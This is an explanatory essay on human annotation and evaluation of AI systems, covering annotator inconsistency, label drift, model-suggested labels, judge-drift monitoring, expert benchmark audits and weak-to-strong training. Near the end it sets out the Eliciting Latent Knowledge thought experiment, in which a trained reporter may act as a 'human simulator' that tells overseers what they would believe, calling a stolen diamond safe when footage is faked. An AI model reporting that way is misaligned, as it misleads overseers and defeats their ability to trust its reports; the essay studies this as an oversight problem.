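An annotator who rates every request involving children at 90 and every request involving money at 20 would have a ratio of 0 and look perfectly consistent, because the ratings never vary within a theme. Another annotator might read each request closely and rate mild ones at 20 and dangerous ones at 90, whatever the theme. If every theme has a similar mix of requests, this annotator's ratio will be about 1, which the researchers treat as indistinguishable from random. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the requests from harmless to clearly harmful, so some annotators in the "inconsistent" half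 may have been more discerning. The repeated ratings in PRISM are therefore better evidence of missing or unstable preferences than the 18.6% is.

### What the annotators are there to do

How developers should handle a disagreement between annotators depends on both its cause and why they asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as representatives of the public who are entitled to help decide how the system behaves. Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

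| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other | Usually the majority answer |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with each other | Usually the majority answer |
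| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | The share of people who chose each answer |
| Hold authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | Whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a common default |

Suppose that 70% of annotators firmly prefer the short, kind answer for the losing player and 30% firmly prefer the long, blunt one. If their job is to predict what the designers want, and the designers want kindness, the 30% are wrong. If their labels are evidence about what players like, nobody is wrong, and the 70/30 split is the finding. If the annotators have the authority to decide how the model should answer, the 30% have cast valid votes, and the developers need a fair rule for what the minority gets. A Bradley–Terry model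 trained on all the labels would learn the same score difference between the two answers, 0.85, in all three cases.

Developers have given annotators different roles. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They selected annotators partly for agreeing with them, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating annotators as evidence. Coyne gives jury learning, in which developers openly choose which groups of annotators decide a case and in what proportions, as an example of authority.

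A company can't consistently claim that annotators represent the public while dismissing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a company might appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while keeping control of it. Evidence and authority can go together, however. A jury's verdict counts both because jurors are likely to find the truth and because the court chose them at random.

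Vague instructions alone can also cause disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Two people with identical opinions might then give different labels because they are answering different questions. Each would label consistently, so repeating the task would not expose the problem.

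### Whom a consistency filter removes

The main objection to removing inconsistent annotators, as a way to get rid of slips and non-attitudes, is that it may also remove people with real but unsettled views. Someone who thinks that kindness and useful advice both matter might choose the kind answer 75% of the time, depending on which consideration is on their mind. Their self-agreement would be 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, the same as that of someone who always prefers kindness but picks the wrong answer by mistake 25% of the time. A filter that requires 0.7 would remove both people but keep anyone who always picks the longer answer without reading either, since their self-agreement would be 1.

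Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say a 75% tendency is a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They propose excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but handling constructed preferences by asking better questions and interpreting the answers with care. They leave open whether filtering would improve reward models. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on distinguishing non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which in their study depended on judging whether anyone could have a preference about the content.

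How much the objection matters depends on the annotators' role. Designers who want annotators to apply a policy lose little by removing those who apply it erratically. But if they want to find out what a community thinks, removing undecided people makes the community look more certain than it is. It may also shift the average, as the 13-point gap in PluriHarms suggests. The objection is strongest when annotators hold authority. A panel that represents the public has no more reason to exclude undecided members than an election has to exclude voters who might have chosen differently on another day.

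Filtering individual answers does less damage than filtering people, because someone may have no opinion about greetings but firm opinions about medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, and that the inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. Offering "no preference" as an answer would let annotators do some of the filtering themselves. Earlier survey research found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

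### Data that would settle the cause

The most useful addition is a small set of hidden repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per annotator are more informative about a task as a whole than about one person. With 20 repeats, the standard error of one person's self-agreement is about 0.11, too large to distinguish 0.58 from 0.70. With 100 such annotators, the standard error for the group falls to about 0.01, which is easily small enough. To find the cause of one particular split, such as the one over the losing player, about 100 people would have to judge that pair twice, and the standard error would still be 0.05.

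When an annotator labels the same item twice and gives conflicting answers, the repeat alone doesn't show whether one answer was a slip or the annotator's view is unsettled. Researchers could find out by showing the annotator both answers and asking which they stand by. An annotator who slipped should reject one answer, while one who is torn should be able to defend both. VariErr comes close to this design. Researchers should let annotators review their own reasons before seeing anyone else's, to avoid persuading them.

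Swapping the order of the two answers would also expose people who pick whichever comes first, and rewording the question would expose judgements that depend on its phrasing. Interviews could reveal whether annotators understood "helpful" in the same way. If someone consistently prefers the blunt answer, even when the order and wording change, and gives a reason that they still accept a month later, there is little reason to call their label an error or a non-attitude.

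Few existing datasets allow any of these checks. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank, the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single combined label. HelpSteer2 originally published only averages and later added the individual labels. Even with those, researchers can't separate the causes in the table unless the same annotators label the same items again. Annotators who repeat an item too soon may remember their first answer and seem more certain than they are, but if they repeat it much later, their criteria may have changed.

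## Whether the standard stays the same while labels are collected

Suppose an annotator called "You are sick at this game" acceptable in March and abusive in June. If this was not a slip, the annotator's standard has changed although the comment has not. This is label drift, and it can happen in at least four ways:

- The annotator's threshold moved. The instructions are the same, but it now takes less for the annotator to call a comment abusive.
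- Someone revised the criteria. For example, the platform may have decided that ambiguous slang counts as abuse.
- The concept changed in society, so people in general now call more kinds of remark abusive.
- A model influenced the label. In June, the annotator's screen showed the model's answer next to the comment.

### Thresholds that move when examples become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue half of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group, for whom the share stayed at 50%, judged the dots much as before.

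In follow-up experiments, the shift still happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to stay consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people reduced the shift but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue. People also saw more neutral faces as threats when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

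Successful moderation makes abuse rarer, which can lead annotators to label more borderline comments as abusive. Suppose 30% of comments are clearly abusive and 20% are borderline, and annotators call half of the borderline ones abusive. They will report 40% abuse. A new filter then cuts clear abuse to 10%, and the annotators start calling three-quarters of the borderline comments abusive. They will report 25% abuse, but by their original standard the figure would be 20%. The labels therefore understate the filter's effect, showing a drop of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

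People don't always widen a category when examples of it become rare. In earlier studies of tasks such as searching baggage X-rays for weapons, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback explains much of the difference. They repeated the dot task online with 51 usable participants and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The same participants became less willing to say "blue" when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing when they got no feedback. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

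Annotators who are never told whether their answers are "right" are like participants in the no-feedback condition, so their categories are more likely to widen. Training with immediate corrections could have the opposite effect, and that effect may last. In a second experiment, which used shapes, people who had just finished a round with feedback showed no widening in the next round without it.

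### Criteria that people learn by grading

Annotators may also change the rule itself. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. Users can edit the criteria that the tool suggests, and they mark outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match those marks.

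The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Grading some outputs before writing any criteria did not solve the problem, because people kept refining the criteria as they graded more, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen. The study covered only nine people using one tool, so it can't show how common criteria drift is, but it does show that a grader's first criteria may be incomplete.

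Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied this effect in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). They asked experts and lay users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed between the two stages in all three groups. They also became more similar, because after reading the output every group wrote criteria about its features.

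Criteria may converge only because everyone has read the same answer, which could be mistaken for growing agreement about what makes an answer good. If a meal plan lists calories for every dish, several people may independently add "lists calories" to their criteria without anyone thinking of the allergy warning it lacks. Experts and lay users sometimes responded to errors and gaps in the output, but the language models did not. Szymanski and colleagues therefore warn that criteria written by models alone may reinforce a flawed answer. Experts had written many of their criteria from the prompt alone, which is a good reason to consult them before any output exists.

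### Concepts that change in society

Many everyday concepts have changed over time. Levari and colleagues note that Webster's dictionary in 1960 defined aggression as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", while people now also apply the word to behaviour such as making too little eye contact. Abuse, bullying and trauma have widened too. The researchers take no position on whether this is good or bad. They suggest that one cause may be that instances of these concepts have become rarer, but this is a conjecture because their experiments lasted hundreds of trials, not decades.

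A dataset of old labels can become outdated in this way even if every annotator was careful and consistent. To test for this, researchers can recruit new people in the same way as the first panel and give them the old items with the old instructions. This is better than asking the original annotators to relabel the items, which would not isolate the cause because their own thresholds may have changed. If the new panel calls more of the comments abusive than the first did, a plausible explanation is that people now use the word more broadly, although the panels may also differ by chance or in the kinds of people on them.

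### Labels that move towards the model

Labelling is slow, so researchers may have a model suggest labels and ask people to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five annotators read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

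| Model | Average F1 against unassisted labels | Average F1 against labels made with that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns, and only the reference labels had changed. Without help, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw its suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. The conclusions about the conversations also changed. Unassisted annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 excerpts, and annotators with text suggestions from GPT-4 found it in 19.

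The assisted annotators were no faster, but they felt more confident. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the others, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

The higher scores are not evidence that GPT-4 spotted themes people had missed, because its scores would also rise if it persuaded people to accept its mistakes. The experiment can't rule out that the annotators were right to accept its suggestions, though, because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation. One useful check would be to score GPT-4 against the labels made with Llama's help. If suggestions mainly help people see what is in the text, GPT-4 should score higher against those labels than against unassisted ones. This check would be imperfect, because the two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people.

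Asking annotators to answer before they see the suggestion avoids the problem. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends against having people correct a model's scores, partly because developers often feed the corrections back into the model as examples. It adds that grading independently is harder and still allows criteria drift. It instead proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, and that a model then look for them in each answer.

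### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats can also reveal a moving threshold, but only if researchers look at the direction of the changes. Suppose an annotator changes 16 of 80 labels. Eight changes in each direction would look like noise, but fifteen changes to "abusive" and one to "acceptable" would suggest that the threshold had moved.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later as hidden repeats for each researcher. One researcher gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the other to 84%. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the changes had no clear direction.

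But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The repeated items could not show whether the annotator's threshold had moved, because each repeat compared two judgements within the same batch. The batches also contained different items, so part of the rise may be due to chance. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have been a better test. The researchers shuffled papers from 2019 and 2026 together within each batch, so a moving threshold would affect both years. Their comparison between the years is therefore more reliable than either year's rate alone.

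### A frozen set of items

A frozen set is a collection of items with fixed human labels, and researchers rescore the items at intervals. The set is especially useful when the judge is a language model, because a provider can update the model without notice.

Suppose a model judge grades a chatbot's answers, and the pass rate falls from 80% to 74%. The developers also have a frozen set of old answers. The same judge used to pass 80% of those and now passes 75%. The old answers have not changed, so the judge must have become stricter. If its shift is the same on both sets, the chatbot's own change is:

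(74 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −1 percentage point

Five of the six points therefore come from the judge. Developers who looked only at the first pair of numbers might withdraw an update that had done almost no harm.

The shift may not be the same on both sets. If the judge has become stricter only about long answers, and the chatbot now writes more of them than the frozen set contains, the change in the judge could account for all six points. Running the old judge on the new answers would show whether it does, if the old version is still available.

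The one-point estimate is also imprecise. Suppose each of the chatbot's pass rates comes from 1,000 answers, and that in the frozen set of 200 answers, ten changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The standard error of the estimate is then about 2.4 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a six-point decline in the chatbot to a four-point improvement.

The frozen answers can show that the judge changed, but the developers need human labels to tell whether it improved. If people had passed only 75% of those answers, the judge may have stopped being too lenient. The developers would have to compare the grades answer by answer, because two graders can pass the same number of answers but disagree about which ones should pass.

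### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this comparison for continuous monitoring. One test checks for falling scores on new answers. Another regularly has the current judge score an item from a frozen set and compares that score with the human label. Checking for a change after every item creates many chances for a false alarm. In Li's simulations, a standard test repeated after every item raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

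Li instead treats each check of the frozen set as a bet that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each check multiplies it by a factor. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, the factor is:

1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and q is the average gap at the start. The size of the bet, λ, is chosen before the check. If q is 0.5, g is 0.4 and λ is 1, the money grows by 10%. If the judge has not changed, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100. With five quality scores and a bet in each direction, there are ten bettors, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

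The method then attributes the main alarm to the judge if the frozen-set alarm comes before it or within a set number of items after it. It attributes the main alarm to the system if the frozen-set alarm comes later than that or not at all.

Li tested this on runs of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. When a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, the method identified the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 with summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but Li points out that a lenient judge could hardly set off an alarm for falling scores. In a harder test, the judge was instructed to grade more strictly. When the frozen-set alarm was allowed to come up to 300 items late, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in every run on summaries.

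In half of those 120 runs, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, on the grounds that nobody should trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. That is reasonable, but a verdict of "judge" therefore does not rule out that the system has become worse too. The method also needs enough checks. With 50 frozen items and a check after every 20 new ones, instead of 200 items and a check after every 5, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

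The method assumes that the human labels are still right. Li calls the risk that they have gone out of date "anchor staleness". If people's idea of a good answer changes and the judge changes with it, the judge will move away from the frozen labels and set off the alarm, even though the labels are at fault. Li recommends relabelling the frozen items from time to time.

### When to freeze the criteria and when to revise them

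When a grader revises a criterion, they may be discovering what they meant all along. Suppose someone uses the criterion "kind and useful" to grade answers to a player who keeps losing. The twentieth answer is kind and sounds useful, but it blames the player's internet connection without evidence, so the grader adds "does not invent causes". They would surely have agreed to this at the start but hadn't thought of it.

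Other revisions are harder to defend. If ten answers in a row end with practice drills, the grader may start failing answers without drills only because drills have come to seem normal. One way to check a revision is to ask someone who has not seen the answers whether the new criterion follows from their purpose. The grader can also apply the criterion to the earlier answers and consider whether the resulting grades seem right.

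The case for freezing the criteria is that comparisons need a constant standard. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and the grader would pass 90% of their answers under the old criteria and 70% under the new ones. If the grader revises the criteria after grading the first chatbot, the second will look 20 points worse. Freezing also prevents a company from adjusting the criteria until its own product passes.

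Revising the criteria while labels are collected lets people correct mistakes in them. Criteria that never mention invented causes, for example, will produce consistent scores that miss a serious fault. If Shankar and colleagues are right that people can't fully settle their criteria before grading, the first version will often have gaps like this.

Some concepts are also meant to change with the circumstances. Levari and colleagues observe that what counts as ripe fruit should depend on what other fruit is available, but what counts as a tumour should not depend on how many tumours a radiologist has seen lately. Likewise, whether a response is "the best answer available" should depend on the other answers, but whether it "contains a false statement" should not.

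Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. Graders can revise the criteria freely during a pilot, then freeze them while comparing systems. If they find a serious gap halfway through the comparison, they should regrade everything under the new version. If that is impractical, they can grade a sample under both versions and report how much the revision changed the scores.

### Records that show what changed

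A reader who has only the final labels can't tell whether a change in labeling came from a tired annotator or a better rule. The table lists the records researchers would need to keep and the comparison each one makes possible.

| Possible change | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's threshold moved | Who gave each label, when and in what order | The same person's labels for hidden repeats, including the direction of any changes |
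| Someone revised the criteria | Every dated version of the instructions, and which version each label followed | The same items graded under both versions |
| The concept changed in society | How researchers recruited the annotators, and what they asked them | The old labels and those of a similar new panel with the same instructions |
| A model influenced the labels | Which suggestion each annotator saw, and any answer they gave before seeing it | Labels for the same items from people who saw no suggestions |

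These comparisons can still mislead if two things change at once, for example if new instructions and model suggestions are introduced on the same day. Researchers can avoid this by introducing them at different times or to different groups of annotators. When an annotator changes a label, researchers should also keep the original, along with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise, the dataset will look as though the annotator had applied the final criteria from the start.

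## Who is right when a model and its annotators disagree

Annotators can apply a standard consistently and still be wrong, in which case a model's correct answer counts as an error. As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, the reference labels are 90% accurate, and the model's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. Both are right on 85.5% of the items and both are wrong on 0.5%, so the model scores 86% against the labels. Only the model is right on 9.5% of the items, and only the label is right on 4.5%. The model is therefore right in 68% of the disagreements (9.5/14). The table shows how this changes with the model's accuracy.

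| Model's true accuracy | Score against the labels | Share of disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 90%, copying every labelling error | 100% | No disagreements |

The model in the bottom row has learned every mistake that the annotators make. It is less accurate than the 95% model but gets a perfect score, while a model that is always right gets only 90%. Something like this can happen in practice, because developers often train and test a model on labels from the same annotators.

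A model's score against human labels doesn't show how accurate the model is. A score of 86% could come from a 95% accurate model and 90% accurate labels, or from an 86% accurate model and perfect labels. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside both the model and the labels.

### Experts as a third source

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate translations from a 2020 machine translation competition, marking the errors with the full document in view. For Chinese to English, crowd workers had scored one human translation below all eight machine systems, but the professionals ranked both human translations they saw above all the machines. Most automatic metrics also agreed better with the professionals' rankings than the competition's own human scores did, so testing a metric against those scores could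 have penalised it for a correct ranking.

The professional translators' judgements are also labels, but they are better evidence because the translators knew more, saw more of the text and had to point to specific errors, which another translator can check.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly had experts audit six physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields, along with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed each error to the model, to the grader (the program that compares the model's answer with the reference answer), or to a flaw in the benchmark's question or reference answer.

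| Benchmark | Questions the physicists checked | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 that the model always failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 that the model always failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that the model always failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 that the model always failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
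| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |

Only 19 of the 308 errors were the model's. In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. In one benchmark error, a question required an energy to three decimal places but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

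After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, but the researchers had removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0% to 87.2%, is firmer evidence because they kept 49 of the 50 questions, repairing 29 of them. On CritPt, the published score was 32.3%. The physicists had no access to the official answers, so they derived their own, and the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions with their original wording. Most of the gap therefore came from the answer key or the grading, but the audit can't show which.

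### What a check of disagreements misses

For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This saves them time, but like the review of disputed HateXplain posts, it misses any wrong label that the model's answer matched. The corrections can therefore raise the model's score but not lower it.

In the yes-or-no example, the bias is small. Out of 1,000 items, 100 have wrong labels, and the model makes the same mistake on only 5 of them. If experts settled the 140 disputed items, the model's score would rise from 86% to 95.5%, close to its true accuracy of 95%. The bias is larger when the model makes many of the same mistakes as the annotators. If 40 of its 50 mistakes were on items with wrong labels, only 70 items would be in dispute, and settling them would raise the score from 93% to 99%, although the model would still be 95%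 accurate.

Using one model's failures to find flawed questions may also favour that model over others. Among the three main models, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on two of these four benchmarks before the corrections, and GPT-5.6-Sol led on all four afterwards. Ansari and colleagues also changed how they graded the answers, so the new ranking doesn't prove bias. Checking a random sample of questions, including ones that the models passed, would avoid the problem. The CMT-Benchmark audit avoided it by checking all 50 questions, so its count of 30 flawed ones does not depend on what any model got wrong.

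*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), an audit of image benchmarks, found that label errors are more common among the images that models get wrong. For ImageNet, it used the 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Failure by every classifier is therefore a strong sign of a bad label, but 39% of those 1,892 labels were right.

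Guo's figures also imply that those 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of all the bad labels, so an audit limited to images that every model failed would miss the rest. Each of those other bad labels matched at least one classifier's answer. One likely reason is that the classifiers all learned from ImageNet's own training labels, which probably contain similar mistakes.

People who build difficult benchmarks often keep only the images that models get wrong, so they also collect mislabeled images. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers. But even many bad labels don't always distort a score much. Rescoring the models on these images with corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

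The corrected labels are not certain either. The two relabellings disagree about whether the original label was right for 14% of the ImageNet images.

### Agreement between models is not proof

Asking other models whether a label is correct is cheaper than asking experts, but models that reject the same label may all be making the same mistake. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions to estimate how often this would happen by chance, the rate was 26% to 27%.

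Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Models may also choose the same plausible wrong option. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the key. Degtiarev and colleagues treat these questions as candidates for human review, not as proven errors in the key. They used only three models, two of them small, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger models.

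Asking the same model repeatedly has a similar weakness. On one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but the model gave the sum of their reciprocals each time. A majority vote of the four answers would have confirmed the mistake.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 90 research questions in astronomy. The raters decided whether later papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it again without answering it, or ignored it. Agreement between a non-expert and a team of professional annotators was low, with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed at 0.60. The five models in the study agreed with the professionals at only 0.17 to 0.26. Testing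 one leading model only against the other would have made the labels seem much more reliable than the comparison with people suggests.

The models might be more careful raters than the people, but they probably also share something besides accuracy, such as a similar reading of the categories. If greater care were the whole explanation, and everyone's mistakes were independent, each leading model should agree with either human rater at least as well as the human raters agree with each other. Both models did so with the professionals (kappa 0.21) but not with the non-expert (0.02), although kappas from 90 items are imprecise. Mao concludes that the categories are too loosely defined, in which case the human labels can't show that the models were wrong either.

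### What can replace a full label

In mathematics, nobody needs to know the right answer in advance to check a model's proof. If the model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check does not depend on what mathematicians expected or how often the model is wrong. Among recent AI results, Ansari and colleagues cite a Lean proof that settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof about whole numbers, for example, does not settle a question about fractions.

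In other fields, experts may be able to rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease but have no idea what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here K is the number of options, and q is the share of items on which the model avoids the option that the expert excluded. With four options, a model that picks the excluded option on 5% of items has a q of 0.95, so its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the excluded option, so the model must be wrong on about 15% of items.

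The formula assumes that experts are equally likely to exclude any of the wrong options. Suppose the model is right on 85% of items, but experts exclude only absurd options that it never picks. The formula would give an accuracy of 100%. If experts always exclude the most tempting wrong option, and the model picks that option whenever it is wrong, the formula would give 55%.

Yin and colleagues avoid this by picking one of the options at random for each item, rather than letting experts choose what to exclude. They then ask the specialist in that option whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" excludes that option.

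The method also needs experts who are rarely wrong. If 2% of the exclusions rule out the right answer, the estimate in the example falls from 85% to about 80%. Exclusions also contain less information than full labels, so matching the precision of full labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where A is the model's accuracy. In the example, that factor is about 3.4.

Researchers can also train a model on imperfect labels and hope it becomes more accurate than the labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people teaching models whose knowledge exceeds their own. According to *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), such work has produced models that outperform the weaker models that labeled their training data, but none as good as models trained on correct labels.

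Uzunoğlu and colleagues nearly closed that gap by discarding the labels most likely to be wrong. They trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the weak teacher's activations whether its answer was right. In one test, the teacher answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the student was a much larger model.

| What the student trained on | Student's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
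|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% |
| A random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 12% |
| The labels that the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% | 18% |
| The labels that the trust function rated highest | 80.9% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% |

On these questions, the filtered labels did significantly better than correct labels for one of the eight teacher-student pairs and about as well for five.

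The trust function had learned from correct labels, though on different questions. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method reduces the need for correct labels but does not remove it. It would also be hard to use with a human teacher, because researchers can't read a person's activations. They could ask people how confident they are, but judging by the table, a teacher's confidence can be a much weaker guide.

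### Whether a report reflects the facts or people's beliefs

The problem is harder when people want a model to explain what it knows, because there may be no correct label to compare its report with. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI model controls the vault's security system and predicts what the camera will show. The developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal computations.

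The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A *direct translator* expresses in human terms what the model has worked out. For example, if the model tracks what is at every point in the building, the direct translator might report that "the diamond is in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* instead predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and reports that.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
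|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and faked the footage | Diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the developers train only on cases that people can judge correctly, as in the top two rows, both reporters get perfect scores, however many such cases are added. If a case like the third gets into the training data with the wrong label, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. The model that copied every labelling error had the same problem, but here nobody may ever discover that the label was wrong.

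The vault is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution, since the model has already worked out what is going on. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they counted any plausible failure against a method. Their argument shows that good scores on human labels can't rule out a human simulator, but it doesn't show that training usually produces one.

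The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical footage. In one case the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, so rewarding reporters whose answers differ would count against it. But a reporter that gave the wrong answer in both cases would also pass, because its answers would differ too.

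### Teaching a model's ideas to people

Another way to test whether a model contains knowledge that people lack is to see whether people can learn it from the model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. The researchers were looking for ideas that people didn't have, so no annotator could have labelled them.

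The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it planned to play from alternatives it had considered and rejected. They then kept only directions that passed two tests:

- **Teachable.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions that illustrated the idea. After training on some of these positions, it had to choose the final version's moves more often in others.
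- **New.** The direction had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in games between people.

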